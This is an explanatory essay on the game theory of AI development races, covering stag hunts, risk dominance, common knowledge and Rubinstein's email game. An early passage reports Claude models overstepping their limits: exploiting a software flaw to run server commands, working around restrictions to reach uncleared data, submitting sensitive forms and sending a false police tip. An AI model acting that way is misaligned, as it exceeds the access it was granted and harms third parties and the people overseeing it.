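# Why privately held evidence of AI danger can fail to sustain mutual restraint

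## Private evidence, common knowledge and the choice between racing and restraint

Companies and governments compete to build more capable artificial intelligence, and some of the people who lead that work say openly that it could end in catastrophe. A developer worried about this can show restraint by holding back, or it can race by developing at full speed. Restraint may fail because some developer prefers to race whatever the others do. It may also fail when all the developers would rather hold back but none is sure enough that the others will. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, helps explain the second kind of failure, largely in terms of what each side knows and what it knows about the other's knowledge.

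Two rival developers, A and B, might each test their newest system privately and find misalignment evidence, meaning observations which suggest that the system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Staff at both companies would then think the technology more dangerous than before, but neither company would know that the other had found anything.

Developers do hold evidence of this sort privately, at least for a time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which the company's Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data they had no clearance for. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the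 incidents in late September. One dated from 18 July, when a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, and they fall far short of showing that a catastrophe is likely. But for a week or more the company held observations about its own models that it had not made public, so a rival in the last days of September would have had to guess how worried Anthropic was. The published report still withheld the names of the affected organisations and some of the detail.

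### Four payoffs

What A and B should do depends on how good or bad each outcome is for them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a model small enough to work through by hand. The example below uses one set of numbers in that model.

If both developers hold back, nothing happens and each gets 0. A developer that wins the race with an aligned AI, one that does what its makers intend, gets +1. A developer that loses to a rival's aligned AI gets −1, on the assumption that the loser gives up whatever the winner gains. If the winner loses control of its AI, both suffer the catastrophe and each gets −9. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The probability that an AI built by a racing developer causes a catastrophe for everyone is d.

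The model also assumes that the first superintelligent system can defeat or prevent any later one. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome, so d is the same whether one or two developers race.

From A's point of view there are then four cases.

- Both restrain. A gets 0.
- A races alone. With probability 1 − d it wins and gets 1, and with probability d it gets −9. The average is (1 − d) − 9d, or 1 − 10d.
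- A restrains alone. With probability 1 − d it suffers B's victory, worth −1, and with probability d it suffers B's catastrophe, worth −9. The average is −(1 − d) − 9d, or −1 − 8d.
- Both race. If the winner keeps control, A is as likely to have won as lost, and the +1 and the −1 cancel. Only the catastrophe is left, and the average is −9d.

| Payoff to A | Formula | d = 5% | d = 15% | d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
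| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A races alone | 1 − 10d | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| A restrains alone | −1 − 8d | −1.40 | −2.20 | −3.40 |
| Both race | −9d | −0.45 | −1.35 | −2.70 |

Suppose first that B races. A then does better by racing too, since −9d exceeds −1 − 8d by 1 − d, which is positive unless danger is certain. This is the familiar argument that if somebody is going to build the technology, it had better be us.

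Now suppose that B holds back. A gets 0 by holding back too and 1 − 10d by racing, so A does better by racing only if d is below 10%. At a danger of 5%, A gets 0.5 by racing alone. Each side races whatever the other does, and both end at −0.45 when they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 15%, A gets −0.5 by racing alone, so A prefers to hold back as long as B does. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by abandoning it alone.

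Joint racing is also an equilibrium at 15%, because neither side gains by stopping alone. A game with these two equilibria, in which both sides prefer the cooperative one, is called a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other hunts hares catches nothing.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that the 10% threshold depends only on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, joint restraint becomes stable once d passes 1/(1 + k). The threshold is therefore 10% when k is 9 and 1% when k is 99. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. The model gives a threshold of 50%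 only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Analysts disagree over whether payoffs like these fit the real contest. Katzke and Futerman (2025) also find a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, while Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China.

### How sure of the rival a developer must be

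The LessWrong post points out that once the game is a stag hunt, an agreement to pause needs no enforcement in the strict sense, provided each side is sure the other will comply. It adds that "the hard part is verification and assurance." The same four payoffs show how hard this is, because they determine how confident each side must be of the other's compliance before it will choose to pause.

Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. If B restrains, racing gives A a win where holding back would give it nothing. If B races, racing gives A an even chance instead of a certain loss. Either way A gains one point, but only if the AI stays under control, so the gain from racing is worth 1 − d. Racing also adds a risk of catastrophe, with an expected harm of 9d, but only if B restrains. If B races, somebody will build the dangerous system whether or not A races, so A's racing adds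 no danger.

Restraint is therefore the better choice when p × 9d is at least 1 − d, that is, when p is at least

(1 − d) / (9d).

The required confidence is the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which a developer does better to hold back too. It falls from 100% at d = 10% to 81% at 12%, 63% at 15% and 26% at 30%. A developer that puts the danger at 30% should therefore hold back even if it thinks the rival is more likely to race than not. Below the 10% threshold, no degree of confidence is enough.

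This makes one of the post's arguments less reassuring. The post notes that the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more, and that the heads of other leading Western laboratories have called the risk real or at least not zero. It concludes that, by their own estimates, cooperation is possible in the game-theoretic sense. That is correct, but if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a leader whose estimate is barely above 10% has to be nearly certain that the rival will hold back before doing the same makes sense. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, which the post also considers plausible, a leader who puts the danger at 10% needs to be only about 9% confident. Nobody has measured this ratio, and two sincere executives could easily differ over it by a factor of ten.

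A worse payoff for losing also makes joint restraint harder to reach, although it leaves that restraint stable once reached. The post is right that the badness of losing never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because A does not lose when it races against a rival that has stopped. But A does risk losing if it holds back alone. If losing is worth −3 instead of −1 and everything else is unchanged, the 10% threshold stays the same, but the required confidence at d = 15% rises from 63% to 77%.

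### Risk dominance

Between 10% and certainty there are two equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one A and B will end up in. Joint restraint is better for both, but John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced the idea of risk dominance, also asked which equilibrium is less exposed to a mistake about the other player. In a symmetric two-player, two-action game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better when the other player is equally likely to choose either action.

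Restraint is risk-dominant for A and B when the confidence it requires, (1 − d)/(9d), is below one half. Setting this expression equal to 1/2 gives 2 − 2d = 9d, so d = 2/11, or about 18%. Restraint is therefore risk-dominant when d is above 2/11, and racing is risk-dominant when d is below it.

Comparing the losses from a wrong guess shows the same thing. At d = 15%, a developer that races when its rival restrains ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had also restrained, but a developer that restrains when its rival races ends up 0.85 worse off than if it had also raced. Since restraining alone leads to the larger loss, a developer with no idea what its rival will do should race. Game theorists would therefore call restraint the "risky" action and racing the "safe" one. These labels describe how much a player stands to lose by misjudging the other player, and in an AI race they are almost the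 reverse of what is risky or safe for the world.

When the risk of catastrophe from racing is between 10% and 18%, both developers prefer joint restraint, and it is stable once reached, but a developer does better to race if the other is equally likely to race or hold back. This range depends on the payoffs. It runs from 1% to about 2% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and from 10% to 25% if defeat is worth −3 and catastrophe −9. Other things equal, the range is wider the more developers dread the other side's victory.

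### Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and higher-order doubt

So far p has been taken as given. In practice, A's confidence in B's restraint depends largely on what A thinks B knows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the distinction between mutual and common knowledge with a class waiting for its instructor. Each student already knows that the instructor will be late, so the lateness is mutual knowledge, but each may think she alone knows. Then one student announces that the instructor has told him he will be late. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but now each knows that the others know, knows that the others know that she knows, and so on without end. This is common knowledge. According to the encyclopedia, Stephen Schiffer (1972), Robert Aumann (1976) and Gilbert Harman (1977) each defined it independently.

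Suppose instead that nobody speaks up, and that one student, Ana, sees the message about Peter on the phone of another, Ben. Ana now knows that Ben knows, but she doesn't know whether Ben realises that she knows. That may matter to her if her plans depend on his. Ana can be certain about Peter and still have this higher-order doubt, which is uncertainty about what the other side believes, or about what it thinks one believes.

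A and B started in the same position as the silent students. Each had evidence of misalignment, so the danger was mutual knowledge, but each could have thought it was the only one that knew.

### What doubt about the other side can do

In a numerical example, both developers put the danger at 5% before the tests, a level at which each does better by racing whatever its rival does. Each developer's tests then raise its estimate to 15%.

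If both results were common knowledge, joint restraint and joint racing would both be equilibria. The companies would both hold back if, for example, they had an agreement that each was 95% sure the other would keep, since each needs to be only 63% sure. They would do so even though racing would still be the risk-dominant action. Common knowledge of the danger therefore allows restraint but does not guarantee it, because two companies that each expected the other to race would both race.

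Now suppose the results are private. A has found evidence of danger but thinks there is a 40% chance that B's tests found nothing. A developer whose tests found nothing still puts the danger at 5% and races. So even if A is sure that a worried B would hold back, it can be at most 60% confident that B will. A needs 63% confidence to hold back itself, so it races. B has found the same evidence, has the same doubt about A, and races too. Each then has an expected payoff of −1.35, compared with 0 if both had held back.

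Mutual restraint can still fail when each company knows that the other has the evidence. Suppose a leaked memo shows A that B has it, another leak shows B that A has it, and neither company knows about the leak from its own offices. A no longer doubts that B has the evidence, but it can't tell whether B knows that A has it too. If B doesn't, B is in the position A was in before it saw the memo, and a developer in that position races. If A puts the chance of this at 40%, it can again be at most 60% confident that B will hold back, so it races again.

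The outcome depends heavily on A's 40% doubt about what B had seen, and also on the level of danger. If the leaks had left A with only 10% doubt, its confidence could have been as high as 90%, and restraint could have survived. If the tests had pointed to a 30% danger, the required confidence would have been 26%, and two worried developers with the same 40% doubts could both have held back.

None of these doubts alters which action is risk-dominant, because uncertainty about what the rival has seen does not change a developer's payoffs. Becoming less sure of the danger itself does change them, since it lowers d. At 15%, racing is risk-dominant whether the evidence is private or public. But if the danger is common knowledge, two developers who expect restraint of each other can keep to it at 15% as well as at 30%. Without common knowledge, doubt about the other side can rule restraint out,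 and both developers then play the risk-dominant action.

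## When danger turns an AI race into a coordination problem

Doubt about whether a rival will hold back matters only to a developer that would hold back if it were sure the rival would too. So before asking how evidence spreads, we have to ask whether AI developers' payoffs would lead them to act this way. People who have modelled the race disagree, largely over whether one developer's restraint lowers the danger and whether the other would respond to it.

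In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the pessimistic view in a payoff table before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as skilled people at every kind of mental work. In the table, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Only the order of these payoffs matters. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since it yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Enough danger can make mutual restraint better for a country than racing alone, which turns the game into a stag hunt.

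### What speed buys and what it costs

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, work out when an AI race becomes a coordination problem. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline programme or an accelerated one that neglects risk, and exactly one of them will build AGI. Restraint means choosing the baseline programme, not stopping. The winner's payoff exceeds the loser's by G. If both countries choose the same programme, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, whoever wins.

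Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x whatever the rival does, which is worth (0.5 − x)G. It also causes the country a loss of c if the rival is on the baseline programme, but no further loss if the rival is accelerating, because that has already imposed c on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)G is greater than c, and a stag hunt, which the RAND report calls a coordination game, if it is smaller.

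Suppose the gap is 8 and x is 25%. Speed is then worth 2, so a cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 gives a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate the required confidence, but it follows from the same payoffs. It equals the value of speed divided by c, which is 67% when c is 3 and 20% when c is 10. For a stag hunt, the cost only has to exceed the value of speed, not the whole gap between winning and losing. If going faster would raise a country's chances of winning from 50% to 60%, that value is a tenth of the gap.

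The RAND report also lets the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Joint restraint can then survive even when c is smaller than the value of speed, because each side can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other accelerates. The threat works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, careful development benefits both countries more in the meantime than joint acceleration would, and each can notice when the other speeds up.

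The model treats the prize and the danger as independent, which the paper lists as a limitation. Katzke and Futerman think the two are linked. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it raises the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the system and of undermining liberal democracy. On this argument, anyone who cites the size of the prize as a reason to race is also giving a reason to think c is large. Root likewise finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risk could create conditions for cooperation.

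### Four strategic worlds

In the RAND model, a country never gains by restraining alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different result because the danger in its model depends on who wins. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, though more slowly, and its system is safe. If the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C.

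Take two equally capable states and the lowest level of technological uncertainty that the paper plots. A state that pauses while the other races still wins 18% of the time, and the total risk is about 12% instead of the 15% it would be if both raced. The paper's formulas then give these results:

- Below a C of about 1.6, both states race. The paper calls this world Preemption.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other does and races if the other does. This is Trust, a stag hunt.
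- Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. This is Safe Harmony.

On this scale the running example's catastrophe has a C of 4, so at its 15% danger the game is a stag hunt in both models. But doubling the uncertainty lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, which puts a C of 4 in Safe Harmony. Racing improves a side's odds less when the outcome is less predictable, so a side that pauses alone gives up less.

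The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Once C passes about 1.4, a leader that would win an equal-speed contest 88% of the time pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has paused. Between these values, only the leader pauses, and better information about its intentions wouldn't help, since the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped.

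Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of C are rising and that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These are evidence that people worry more, but they do not show that any government rates a catastrophe at 1.6 times the value of winning, or at any other multiple.

### Why the catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model

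Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that making the catastrophe worse does not deter the race. Tan models two players near the end of the race, each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other. The first to deploy incurs a cost and, if the system is aligned, takes nearly the whole prize. If the system is misaligned, both players suffer the same loss.

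Suppose the chance of misalignment is 15%, the prize is worth 1, deploying reduces a player's payoff by 0.1, and a catastrophe reduces each player's payoff by 9. Deploying first is worth 0.85 − 1.35 − 0.10 = −0.60, while letting the rival deploy is worth −1.35. A rational player therefore deploys, despite expecting a loss. If a catastrophe instead reduces each player's payoff by 18, the two values become −1.95 and −2.70. Deploying is still better by 0.75, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same whoever deploys.

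Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes big enough to make deploying better than following but too small to make deploying worthwhile in itself. With these numbers, it runs from 0.12 to 1.71. Doubling the catastrophe raises the upper end to 3.29, so more danger makes the problem worse in the sense that the region covers a wider range of prizes.

The algebra is correct, and it conflicts less with the other models than it seems to. The RAND cost also cancels when the rival accelerates, as does the catastrophe in the running example when B races. Tan's model differs because the rival always goes ahead. If the rival would wait too, waiting would be worth about 0, and nobody would give that up for −0.60. Tan makes the same point when contrasting the paper with RAND's. The RAND model describes a choice made before the race, whereas in Tan's model the race is under way and the opponent's acceleration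 is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred."

Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports the same point. In a nuclear standoff, a side that waits survives, and the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage a war would cause. The formula for that prize is the same as the formula for the upper edge of the suicide region when the follower gets nothing. The prospect of a shared catastrophe therefore deters, provided that holding back can avert it.

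The result also requires the follower's share of the prize to be close to zero. In the example above, a player would stop wanting to deploy first if the follower got about 44% of the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AGI race could completely dominate the losers. They also challenge the main assumption, arguing that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and a country's own conduct affects what its rival does. Still, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents another model in which, above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

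The right assumption probably depends on the stage of the race. If two companies each expect the other to release a finished system next week, their situation is close to Tan's case. They have more time to see and respond to each other's choices if they are still deciding whether to start training a much stronger system.

In Tan's model, if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the catastrophe term no longer cancels out, and a larger catastrophe gives that player more reason to deploy first. If a catastrophe means a loss of 9, a five-percentage-point advantage in the probability of alignment adds 0.45 to the value of going first. Tan calls this the saviour premium. The premium is negative if a player thinks its own system is the more dangerous one. A developer may reasonably think so when its tests have just found misalignment in its own model and it has no bad news about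 the rival's. It then has a reason to wait even if the rival will not. Evidence that advanced AI in general is dangerous gives it no such reason, because that danger is the same whoever deploys.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of an existential one, would not stop the race unless it led governments to impose liability or made the players share the prize. This follows from the model because a disaster can change a player's estimate of the damage but not the rival's plans. In a stag hunt, however, a disaster that everyone saw could change what each side expected the other to do.

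### Racing, pacing, or either

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model the race over time, so each firm can respond to the other. At every moment, a firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, representing the progress of alignment research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can occur at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Pacing means advancing with the safety threshold.

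A firm that slows alone from full speed to g loses (1 − g)α of profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − g)β, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). The losses from slowing alone and slowing together are the two cutoffs in the paper's Theorem 1. The theorem compares them with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the true, possibly rising, rate.

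When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps two firms that start level at the threshold pacing for ever. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper one, pacing is still an equilibrium and universal racing is not. (The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, not on its history.)

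In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, and one firm is exactly at the safety threshold with a small lead. If both firms race, the leader's expected profits are worth 0.3448 per unit of its current profit flow. If the leader instead slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up and keeps going, then starts racing again, it gets 0.3396. The leader therefore races, because a short period without risk doesn't quite make up for losing its lead.

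Yet two firms that start level get 0.4 each by pacing for ever, against 0.3448 by racing. If the rival joined in once it had caught up, the leader's slowdown would be worth about 0.370, by the paper's formulas. Slowing down risks a loss of 0.005 for a possible gain of 0.025, so the leader should try it if it thinks the rival is at least about 17% likely to join. That is far below the 63% required in the running example at a danger of 15%. The threshold is so low because the leader would see at once if the rival kept racing, and could then resume racing itself. The same paper shows that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

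A lead can also take a firm out of the middle range. At an effective hazard of 0.6, two level firms could sustain either outcome. But the leader in this example would get 0.385 by racing and only 0.370 by slowing down, even if it were certain that the rival would slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh also point out that if safety is already far behind the frontier, the leader races forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Evidence that arrives late may therefore do less good than the same evidence a year earlier.

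Racing stops being an equilibrium at high hazards because the leader's restraint lowers the risk, at least until the rival catches up. In Tan's model, by contrast, restraint only changes who causes the disaster. The firms in the present model care only about lost profits, and according to the paper, pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

### Could a few company heads settle it?

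Even in a stag hunt, the players must still move from joint racing to joint restraint. In *An easy coordination problem?*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) asks why this should be so hard. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all call AI a huge risk to humanity while they compete to build it. They are few, rich and powerful, and they can easily talk to one another. Grace questions whether, if they decided together to pause, they would really fail to persuade the other people they needed or to work out how to police the pause. China's leader would also have to agree, and she asks what stops anyone from approaching him.

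The argument has force if the game is a stag hunt, where a few players who can talk have a good chance of reaching the better equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same four people would each still race, however long they talked. Grace (2026) thinks the payoffs are roughly those of a stag hunt, arguing in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for the selfish.

Fudenberg and Koh record that Amodei publicly called in September 2026 for slowing frontier AI development so that safety work could catch up, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. We would expect such statements from leaders who would hold back if they were sure the others would too. But a leader who intended to race regardless would also want the others to slow down, so the statements alone cannot settle which game these companies are in.

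A company head's stakes may also differ from the company's. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* commented that, for an individual, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. Anyone who values winning that highly needs to see more danger before preferring a joint pause.

### The range in which private evidence matters

Tan's model has no place in the following table, because it does not let the rival choose restraint. The other models put the boundaries here:

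| Model and measure of danger | Joint racing only | Either outcome | Joint restraint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*: probability of catastrophe, if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good | below 10% | 10% to 100% | never |
| Abraham and colleagues: shared cost divided by the value of speed | below 1 | above 1 | never |
| Roussel and colleagues: cost of catastrophe, for equal rivals and low uncertainty | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
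| Fudenberg and Koh: effective hazard in the worked case | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | above 1 |

What each developer knows about the other's evidence matters only when the danger is in the middle range. Below that range, developers race even if the danger is common knowledge. Above it, a developer's own evidence is reason enough to hold back, whatever it believes about its rival.

The width of that range depends heavily on whether a second racer adds to the danger. In the running example it adds none, since the winner's AI can stop the loser's. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* acknowledges in its comments section that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, restraint would be the only equilibrium at high levels of danger. Suppose that, when the winner's AI stays under control, the loser's is still a quarter as likely to cause a catastrophe as the winner's was. With the running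 example's payoffs, restraint is then the best choice whatever the rival does once d passes 44%. If the loser's AI is just as dangerous as the winner's, that threshold falls to 11%, and private doubts can do harm only when d is between 10% and 11%.

All these boundaries apply to players who agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information and leave private information to later work. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective quantity and also leave differing beliefs to later work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know how the hazard depends on capability and where the safety threshold lies.

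When evidence is private, a developer whose estimate of the danger is in the middle range may face a rival that has found nothing and whose estimate is still below that range. In the running example, with the danger at 15%, a 40% chance of facing such a rival was enough to make the worried developer race. In Fudenberg and Koh's case, where a developer loses so little from a failed slowdown, the chance would have to be about 83%.

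## The email game: why confirmed warnings can leave both developers racing

A worried developer that races because its rival may have found nothing can tell the rival what it has found and ask for a reply. If messages always arrived at once, and both sides knew this, a single message would be enough. Computer scientists and economists have studied what happens when each message has a small chance of being lost, and some of their results are much worse than one would expect.

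### The coordinated attack problem

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes a puzzle that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A won't attack until he knows the message arrived, so General B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. But B won't attack until he knows the acknowledgement arrived.

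No number of acknowledgements solves the problem. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack after ten delivered messages and never left one general attacking alone. The sender of the tenth message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. The other general would then have to attack even if the message hadn't arrived, so nine messages would be enough. The same reasoning reduces nine to eight, and eventually to none, which is impossible because B would never have heard of the attack.

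These generals insist on certainty, which real commanders rarely have. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) show that the generals can almost solve the puzzle by accepting a small risk and obeying orders fixed in advance. The first general attacks whenever he learns that the enemy is unprepared, and the second attacks whenever he hears from the first. If messengers fail 1% of the time, the two divisions attack together on 99% of the occasions when they should. The problem returns when each general decides at the last moment whether attacking is in his own interest, as rival AI developers normally do.

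### Rubinstein's game, played by two developers

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the puzzle into a game between two self-interested players. There are two possible states of the world, and only one player learns which is true. In the more likely state, no message goes out. In the other, the informed player's computer automatically emails the other player's, which automatically sends a confirmation. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has the same small probability e of getting lost. Each player then sees how many messages have reached its own computer and chooses an action.

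Rubinstein's game can be restated for AI using the running example's payoffs. Suppose A and B both initially think there is a 60% chance the danger is 5% and a 40% chance it is 15%. A's tests reveal which is true. If the danger is 15%, A's computer sends B a warning, and the confirmations begin. All the messages are truthful. The closest published version is Morris and Shin's, in which the cautious action is better in the bad state whatever the other player does. Here, racing is likewise better when the danger is 5%, whatever the other developer does.

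With e at 1%, the argument goes as follows.

1. A finds that the danger is 5%, so it races.
2. B hears nothing. It is just possible that the danger is 15% and A's warning went astray, but the probability of this is only 0.7%. B races.
3. A has sent a warning and received no confirmation. Either the warning got lost, which has probability e, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has probability (1 − e)e. The chance that the warning got lost is therefore e divided by the sum of the two, or 1/(2 − e), which is 50.3%. If it did get lost, B has heard nothing and races. A's confidence in B's restraint is thus at most (1 − e)/(2 − e), or 49.7%. It needs 63%, so it races.
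4. B has received the warning, confirmed it and heard no more. There is a 50.3% chance that the confirmation got lost, which would leave A without a reply, and A would then race. B too is at most 49.7% confident, and it races.

The same calculation applies at every later step. After a hundred confirmations, the developer waiting for the next one still thinks its own last message was slightly more likely than not to have been lost, and it knows that a rival who missed that message would race.

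By then both developers know about the danger, and each knows that the other knows. Each is unsure only whether the rival received its latest confirmation. This doubt matters because the rival's choice depends on whether it did. If it didn't, the rival has a similar doubt about the message before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, back to a developer that has heard nothing and has a good reason to race.

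More reliable equipment doesn't help. At a loss rate of 1%, an average of 99 messages arrive before one fails. Cutting the loss rate to one in a million raises the average to almost a million, but a developer whose last message is unconfirmed is still slightly less than 50% confident that it arrived. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp discontinuity. Joint action is an equilibrium when the players have common knowledge of the state, but not when their knowledge of what each other knows stops at some finite level, however high.

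Morris and Shin show that the argument works however improbable the harmless state is beforehand, provided messages are reliable enough. Suppose A and B had started out 95% sure that the danger was 15%. If B then heard nothing, it would put an 84% probability on the harmless state, and the rest of the argument would follow as before. Yet if neither developer could have learned anything more, both would have put the average danger at 14.5%. Each would then have needed 66% confidence in the other, which an agreement they both trusted could have provided.

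*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) generalizes this comparison using common q-belief, which weakens common knowledge by replacing "knows" with "believes with probability at least q". Two people with no information can have common q-belief in a likely event for a high q. If they instead receive information with the structure of the email game, they never have common q-belief in that event for any q of one half or more.

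### Where the unravelling stops

When the danger in the bad state is 30% instead of 15%, B still races if it hears nothing. With its first warning unconfirmed, A can still be up to 49.7% confident that B will hold back, but it now needs only 26% confidence to hold back itself. So A can hold back as soon as its tests show the danger, without waiting for a reply. When B receives the warning, it knows that A has seen the danger and will hold back, so B holds back too. Both developers therefore hold back whenever the first message arrives, which is 99% of the time, and the later confirmations make no difference.

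Restraint can survive in almost exactly the cases where it is risk-dominant. At a loss rate of 1%, it can survive once the danger in the bad state is above 18.3%, and it becomes risk-dominant at 2/11, or about 18.2%. The two thresholds converge as the loss rate falls. The match arises because an unconfirmed message leaves its sender with roughly even odds about the rival, and the risk-dominant action is by definition the better one at even odds.

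In Rubinstein's game, the risky action is worth taking only if a player is more than 50% confident that the other will take it too. *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (de Jaegher, 2007) gives the payoffs. Each player gains M if both choose the action that suits the true state, and a player that takes the risky action alone loses L, which is larger than M. The required confidence is therefore L/(L + M), or 67% if L is 2 and M is 1.

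The email game is therefore a weaker reason for pessimism than it first appears. It shows only that imperfect communication can defeat restraint when each side would race at even odds. Restraint still isn't guaranteed at 30%, because joint racing remains an equilibrium.

Morris and Shin also examine generals who share the same objectives, so each suffers as much when the other attacks alone as when he does so himself. Attacking is then risk-dominant, and coordination survives. The effect would be even stronger for A and B. If each cared as much about the other's payoff as about its own, one side's gain from winning would offset the other's loss, and only the catastrophe would matter. Holding back would never be worse than racing, at any level of danger.

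### Fewer messages, and binding ones

The endless exchange of confirmations is part of the problem. If A's computer sends one warning and B's sends no reply, then at a danger of 15%, A can be 99% confident that B has received the warning, far more than the 63% A needs. Both can then hold back whenever the warning arrives. Morris and Shin point out that this single message, once received, creates common 99%-belief in the danger, which a hundred confirmations would not.

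One confirmation does little harm. If the exchange always stops there, B holds back when it gets the warning and A holds back when it gets the reply, so both hold back 98% of the time. De Jaegher shows that with a fixed limit on automatic messages, joint action requires every permitted message to arrive. With a limit of 100 messages and a danger of 15%, A and B would both hold back only 37% of the time. De Jaegher also finds that the informed player prefers one confirmation and the other player prefers none, because each never takes the risky action alone under the limit it prefers.

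Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, make messages voluntary and costly. In one equilibrium the players ignore messages. In another the informed player sends a single message, and the two coordinate whenever it arrives. But de Jaegher, analysing a slightly modified version of their game, finds that players can also get stuck in equilibria with long chains of confirmations. If B expects A to wait for a tenth message, B has reason to wait as well. At a 1% loss rate, two developers who expected a chain of fifty messages would both hold back only about 60% of the time, compared with 99% if they relied on a single message.

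De Jaegher argues that sensible players would not get stuck like this if they could send an "OK" without having received anything. In the paper's example, Rowena and Colin are trying to meet at the cinema. If Rowena gets an "OK" to a message she never sent, she should conclude that Colin hopes to go, not that he is cheating, because he would hardly go to the trouble of sending it if he meant to stay at home. On this reasoning, equilibria that require more than one confirmation fail standard tests of rationality.

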